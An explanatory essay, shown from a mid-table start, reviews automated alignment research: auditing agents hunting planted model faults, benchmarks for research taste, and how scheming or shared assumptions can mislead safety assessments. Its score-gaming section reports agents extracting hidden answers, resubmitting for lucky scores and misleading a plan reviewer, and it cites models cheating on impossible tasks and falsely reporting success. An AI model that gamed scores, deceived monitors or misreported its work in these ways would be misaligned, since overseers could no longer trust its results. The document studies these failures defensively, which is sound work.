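| Helper model writes the start of the target's answers | 51.6% |
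| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent used the second of these tools to identify the model that flatters Anthropic's staff. When the model had to write a user's message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent could tell what to test.

The three best tools hardly helped without the helper model. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped slightly with the easiest models, but on average they made the agent do worse with models that had the stronger training against confessing. In one case, the hidden fault was faking solutions to impossible coding problems. Such a tool pointed to competitive programming, which was close, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and didn't find the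 fault.

The results give some reason to doubt that planted faults resemble natural ones. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest type, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. If the way of planting a fault matters this much, success rates for planted faults don't show how often an auditor would find a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training tends to leave a small, readable trace in a model, whereas a fault that arises during normal training may be more spread out.

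Planted faults are still useful for ruling tools out, because a tool that can't find a planted fault is unlikely to find a subtler one. Tools that help with several types of model are also preferable, since nobody knows which type is most realistic.

Allowing ten guesses is also a weakness, because a real auditor with ten suspicions has to work out which one is true. The list of behaviours is now public, so a future model that remembers it could name ten of the 14 every time and succeed in 71% of cases without investigating anything. Haiku 4.5 is older than the benchmark, so memorisation can't explain the current results.

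### How agents game the score

The agents in the April experiment found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the result. They also worked out hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and resubmitting, since a higher score meant the new answer was right.

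Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted them, and the agents found new tricks after the researchers blocked the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

In August, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 methods won, and only one reached the top three for its failure.

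The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. The agents and the reviewer that confirmed the cases both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer may miss the same things the agents do. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to mention plans to cheat, but warns that future models' reasoning might not.

Gaming a score is even more tempting when the goal is vague. Suppose several agents write an essay and a language model marks each draft. If the same draft gets a slightly different mark each time, resubmitting it is an easier way to get the top mark than looking for new evidence. Asking the agents halfway through to do better research may not help if their original instructions were to maximise the mark. Once the score has reached its maximum, however, agents may invent harder tests and improve their methods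 on those, so a steadily rising score isn't always the sign of a good run.

### Making a score harder to game

Hiding the test answers is the most obvious protection, but in April, agents extracted hidden answers from the scores. In August, agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers and received only total scores, which prevented this. Even a well-hidden test loses its value if researchers keep using it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues had used their unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they treated Petri as the real test.

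Using several independent measures makes a large difference. When one team of agents had a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the headroom, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

Some of the measures should also cover what a method might damage. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The method with the highest safety score got 48 points, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests, and the researchers rejected it. The best method that passed every check got 21.6.

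A transfer test checks whether a method still works in a new setting, and it matters how different that setting is. In April, the shortcuts for mathematics and code also worked on harder problems of the same kind, presumably because the most common answer to a competition problem is usually right too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

Transcripts can show how an agent got its score, but there is far too much to read. Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method in a short paper before training, and rejected methods whose code didn't match the paper. The agent couldn't change the paper afterwards, so it couldn't invent a better reason for its method once it knew the result. A researcher can also copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what it is trying to achieve. The copy may not answer honestly, so the agent's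 actions are better evidence, but a strange answer shows where to start reading. This is especially useful to a researcher who already thinks the run went well and would otherwise look only for confirmation.

All these protections require a benchmark. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will be too new or too rare to have one, and that others will appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. The benchmarks in their study had about 200 questions on average, so a failure that occurs once in a million answers would show up in only about one in 5,000 such tests.

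## Judging alignment research that has no score

Researchers can't turn some alignment questions into benchmarks because nobody can find out the right answer in time. For example, a developer might want to know whether the training that makes today's models honest will also work on a future model that can tell when people are testing it. Experiments on today's models are relevant, but they can't settle the question because the future model doesn't exist yet.

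In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call a question *conceptual* if it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by arguing about it. Examples include whether people have free will and whether a formal definition of fairness captures what people mean by the word.

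### Hard to do and hard to check

Someone can say in a minute which of two safety projects they think will matter more, but it may take years to find out whether they were right. Formal proofs are easier to check because a computer can do it, even when the theorem took years to prove.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success and *fuzzy* if it doesn't (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to check. People can't say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they can nearly always tell whether it does. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because adding reviewers helps when their mistakes are random but not when they all make the same mistake.

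Some alignment questions are also dangerous to answer by experiment. For example, one could learn whether a model would take over a company's computers by giving it the chance. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that alignment may lack tasks with safe feedback from real outcomes, while capabilities research has many such tasks.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

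Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important. Cooper and colleagues therefore built LMCA, a dataset of 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Human raters scored each critique on qualities such as how central its target is to the text and how successfully it attacks that target. A model is scored on how closely its own ratings of the critiques match the human ones.

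One of the texts contains an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique at most 0.1 out of 1 for strength, presumably because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters gave nearly full marks to a critique of the second premise: calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means accepting her moral views.

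The close agreement in this example supports the idea that people can judge arguments without first agreeing on conclusions. But Emery Cooper scored 946 of the 951 critiques, and nobody else scored more than 211, so the benchmark mostly measures agreement with Cooper. A model could also do well by recognising style, because the long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote are almost always strong, while the model-written ones are disproportionately weak. And someone who rates every argument correctly can still weigh them badly and reach the wrong conclusion.

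### TASTE

One way to judge a research proposal is to carry it out and see what happens. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) builds a benchmark from 50 proposals for safety experiments, each meant to occupy up to two people for four months with $15,000 of computing a month. Running all 50 would take up to 33 person-years and $3 million of computing, and someone would still have to decide which results mattered, so the benchmark uses expert opinion as its ground truth.

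Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Each proposal went to four of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. The four scored it from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs never talked to each other, so each pair's scores could be used to check the other's. The table shows how often both pairs preferred the same proposal out of two that answered the same question.

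| Scores used as labels | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, "strong" confidence only | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

With discussion alone, agreement stayed near the 50% expected by chance. It rose only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. The 83% comes from only 18 comparisons, so Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. They kept the pairs that passed both filters and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, on which other researchers agreed with the label an estimated 77% of the time.

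The models had to predict which proposal in each pair the researcher had scored higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60%. The 95% margin of error on that score is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.10,

or ten percentage points either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 got about 55 pairs right, and a coin would get 46 on average. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would have reached 60% about half the time.

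Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time. But the ranking of models changes easily. When the researchers asked models for their own judgement instead of a prediction, Claude Opus 5 went from 51% to 62%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test, also got 62%.

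The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is uncertain too, because many pairs share a proposal and so aren't independent. Without the four most common proposals, 52 pairs remain. Fable 5 gets 62% of these right and the researchers about 70%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with taste. Models often focused on how well a proposal answered its research question, although the instructions told them not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when given the question and 47% when not.

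Readers of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their answers. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which is very little time to judge four months of work.

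### What agreement of 77% means

A perfect judge of research might not score 100% on TASTE. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every researcher independently spots it with probability *q*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If agreement is 77%, *q* is about 87%, so about 13% of the labels are wrong. A model that always chose the better proposal would then score about 87%, and a model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the model would have to be reproducing the researchers' mistakes.

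The labels may be better than this, since they come only from confident researchers, while the scores used to check them come from everyone. If the labels were always right and the other researchers were right 77% of the time, a perfect model would score 100%. We can't distinguish between these cases from agreement alone.

Agreement among researchers also can't reveal mistakes they share. If most of them overrate the same fashionable technique, they will agree more often even though they are wrong more often. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38, so the labels may reflect the views of a few people more than expert opinion in general.

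TASTE leaves out pairs of proposals that both look decent, because the researchers' own preferences on them are so unreliable. This makes the labels cleaner, but funders often have to choose between such proposals. The 77% therefore describes how well people do on pairs where one of them sees a large difference. It also depends on which pairs Baig and colleagues removed to stop a few proposals from dominating, and removing different pairs would have given anything from 70% to 82%.

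### Are the experts right?

Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify 129 disagreements from the discussions. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In these last two kinds of disagreement, a conversation may bring two people closer together while both are still wrong.

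Experts can also miss things that matter. In December 2025 Baig and colleagues picked two of 40 AI-written proposals and slipped them into a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship programme. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Baig and colleagues attribute this partly to models' ability to write good proposals and partly to the limits of quick human review. Both explanations seem right, but two proposals are too few to tell which matters more.

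One alternative is to use what happened later as the ground truth. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gather citations. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives AI agents a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and compares their proposals with what the field published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI, the agents' proposals matched the human community's work poorly. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers pursued than at turning those directions into the specific approaches researchers took.

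This avoids relying on ten people's opinions, but it still measures popularity. An agent that proposes an excellent idea would lose marks if the community neglected it. Publication does require someone to do the work, which helps because the experts in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's studies rated ideas differently after seeing them carried out.

Any of these measures can also be gamed. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' past scores, the models often relied on simple rules about which techniques a researcher liked. Such rules might raise a model's score on TASTE but would be useless for judging a new kind of research.

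### Judging the process

People who can't judge a piece of research by reading it can still consider where it came from. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls judging the work itself *output-focused* evaluation and judging how it was produced *process-focused* evaluation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). For example, someone can evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by looking at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it.

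Most judgements combine the two. A detective believes a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligent suspect, who could invent it easily. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs an employee has deliberately hidden. The review is good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the employee.

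When the researcher is an AI, process evidence could come from tools that reveal what the model is trying to do, or from its behaviour on easier tasks. Suppose people can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and see whether it does well on level 2, which is some evidence of how it will do on level 3. This fails if the model is *scheming*, meaning it pursues a hidden goal, because it may behave well only where people can check.

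Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, the question is whether a score improved. In "normal science", people use experiments and proofs to test their interpretations. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a good record of judging normal science, and much alignment research is of this kind, so they should be able to judge such work when AI does it.
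2. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation itself, for instance on which methods help a weak judge find a strong model's mistakes, or on how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones.
3. The improved methods would help people decide when to trust AI with conceptual research.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Some conceptual work is still unavoidable, because someone has to combine the experimental results into a judgement about risk.

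The weakest step is from 2 to 3. A method that helps judges on questions with known answers may not help on questions without them, and Carlsmith accepts that experiments on such methods are harder to run in fields like philosophy. Results don't always carry over even between checkable tasks. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, one of the agents' methods worked in mathematics but made the results worse in coding. Still, the plan doesn't require researchers to take this step all at once. If they can repeatedly test a method on slightly harder questions, they may learn where it stops working.

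Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies need to solve similar problems in biology or business strategy and will spend money on them. But mistakes in those fields may do less harm than a false finding that a model is safe.

### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI agent tries to sabotage the work. They imagine each generation of agents helping to produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming.

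One view is that nobody can safely measure a new model's alignment directly, so researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how relevant the results are to the new model. Judging relevance is a fuzzy task, and people may get it systematically wrong.

Agents that learn from people's feedback on such tasks will pick up people's errors. Training also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose 100 papers contain ten coding slips and ten unjustified assumptions, and reviewers catch 90% of the slips but only 10% of the assumptions, so they find half of the 20 errors. If training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, one slip and nine assumptions remain, and reviewers find only 18% of these.

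In this example, the number of errors that get past the reviewers still falls, from 10 to 8.2. But reviewers who find fewer than two errors in 100 papers may think the work is nearly flawless. Things could also get worse if training produces new errors that happen to look convincing, as Bowkis and colleagues fear.

AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Agents could also produce more papers than anyone can review carefully, and later agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

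In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to give up the idea. Alignment researchers may not get such a correction in time, because the release of a misaligned model could be what exposes the error.

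The premises about proxies and missing feedback seem strong, and they apply to human researchers too. The claim that AI's errors will be harder to find than people's has less support. Bowkis and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But people caught these cases, so they are better evidence that models produce misleading work than that such work goes unnoticed.

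### Ten studies with one flaw

A safety assessment can be wrong even if each study behind it is sound when judged alone. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find no scheming but assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten findings may be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. A safe model passes every study, and a scheming model passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After ten passes, the probability that the model is scheming is

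(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model passes everything. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten studies is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 10.1%,

and the probability that the model is scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9.2%. This is more than 90 times the estimate that treats the studies as independent. The ten studies are worth only a little more than three independent ones, which would have reduced the probability to 11%. A thousand more studies based on the same theory could never bring it below 9.1%.

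Varying the theories that the studies rely on helps much more than adding studies. If five of the ten studies relied on one theory and five on another, and each theory had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the probability would fall to 1.6%. In practice, the developer may not know which assumptions the studies share, because agents with the same training could make the same unstated assumption in papers that appear to use different methods.

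Human researchers share blind spots too, since they read the same papers and often work for the same few organisations. A reader of the forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* objected that it seems to treat research as an engineering problem, and asked how it allows for chance discoveries and ideas from outside the field. Such ideas could expose a shared assumption. Developers could also use models from different companies or start agents from different theories, though models trained on much the same text may still share blind spots.

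### Splitting the problem into parts

One proposed remedy is *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. People might split a question such as "does this experiment show that the model is honest?" into smaller ones, such as whether the code ran as described, whether the model could tell that it was being tested, and whether the test conversations resemble real use. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue about the answer, and ideally a person has to judge only the point that decides the disagreement.

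Splitting the question helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. The criteria for checking the code are fairly clear, but it is still hard to say whether the conversations are realistic enough. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided. Expert physicists might be equally unable to evaluate such work from a superhuman AI. Carlsmith's more modest goal of judging research at the level of top human experts seems much more achievable.

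People then have to combine the answers. Suppose a safety argument has five steps, each 95% likely to be right, and fails if any step is wrong. The whole argument is 77% likely to be right if the steps are independent, but 95% if they all depend on the same assumption and are either all right or all wrong. Here a shared assumption makes the conclusion more likely to be right, whereas in the example of the ten studies it made the evidence much weaker. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no good way to handle such dependencies.

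Another approach is to train agents on a checkable task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent may become very good at predicting something other than honesty.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. The condensed version would score well if another agent could use it to predict the conclusions of the original papers. This would save reviewers a lot of time. The method wouldn't by itself remove a shared flaw, because a condensed version that reproduced a wrong conclusion would also score well.

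A discussion of *Automation collapse* suggests automating less. A convincing argument that a fully automated scheme is safe may also apply to a version in which people define more of the structure, which would be easier to analyse. The discussion adds that this may not always be possible.

Researchers can test some of these remedies on problems whose answers they know. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts a task that experts can judge reliably, and measuring how much each method helps the non-experts. One team could also have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find.

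Another option is to give an agent the notes and code from a finished project and see whether it continues the work as well as the original researchers did. The model must not have seen the project in training, which can be hard to establish. A reader pointed out that *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* listed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorised a paper from December 2025.

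### What the UK institute asked for

UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda for outside researchers, calls for a benchmark that tests *reward models* on research advice, where questions have no single verifiable answer. Reward models score other models' answers during training, so if one gives high scores to advice that merely sounds expert, the model being trained will learn to give such advice.

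The institute also wants realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems on which more capable models do no better (*flat scaling*) or do worse (*inverse scaling*). On most benchmarks, scores rise with each new model, so a researcher can't easily tell whether a new oversight method helped or the model got smarter. Problems that ordinary progress would solve also aren't the ones that most need alignment researchers' attention.

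One source of such problems is the *obfuscated argument*, in which a dishonest AI system makes an argument so complicated that an honest opponent can't efficiently point out the mistake. UK AISI asks for a set of debate questions on which this strategy works. Another suggestion is to hide some of an agent's actions from its judge, to simulate a future in which people can see all of an agent's actions but understand only some of them.

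The institute asks for evidence that scores on the research-advice benchmark are uncorrelated with the general progress that comes from more computing power and training on checkable tasks. TASTE partly fits this description. Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, while the much newer Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and 48%. But TASTE tests only choices between proposals, which is one part of giving advice. A benchmark with random labels would also show no progress, and TASTE's scores are so close to chance, with such wide margins of error, that they can't yet establish that research judgement hasn't improved.

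LMCA has the opposite problem. In early tests its scores rose with models' general capabilities, so it would be less useful for isolating the effect of a new oversight method. In August 2026 the team combined it with two other benchmarks that test reasoning without feedback from experiments (Cooper and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Using several benchmarks should make the result depend less on one rater's opinions.

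A larger version of TASTE would take fairly little of researchers' time. The original ratings and discussions took about 90 hours, so collecting ten times as many independent pairs would take perhaps 900, and would shrink the margin of error on a score of 60% from ten points to about three. Recruiting researchers with different views about alignment would matter at least as much, because if the raters shared a mistaken assumption, a larger benchmark would only give a more precise measure of how well models agree with them.
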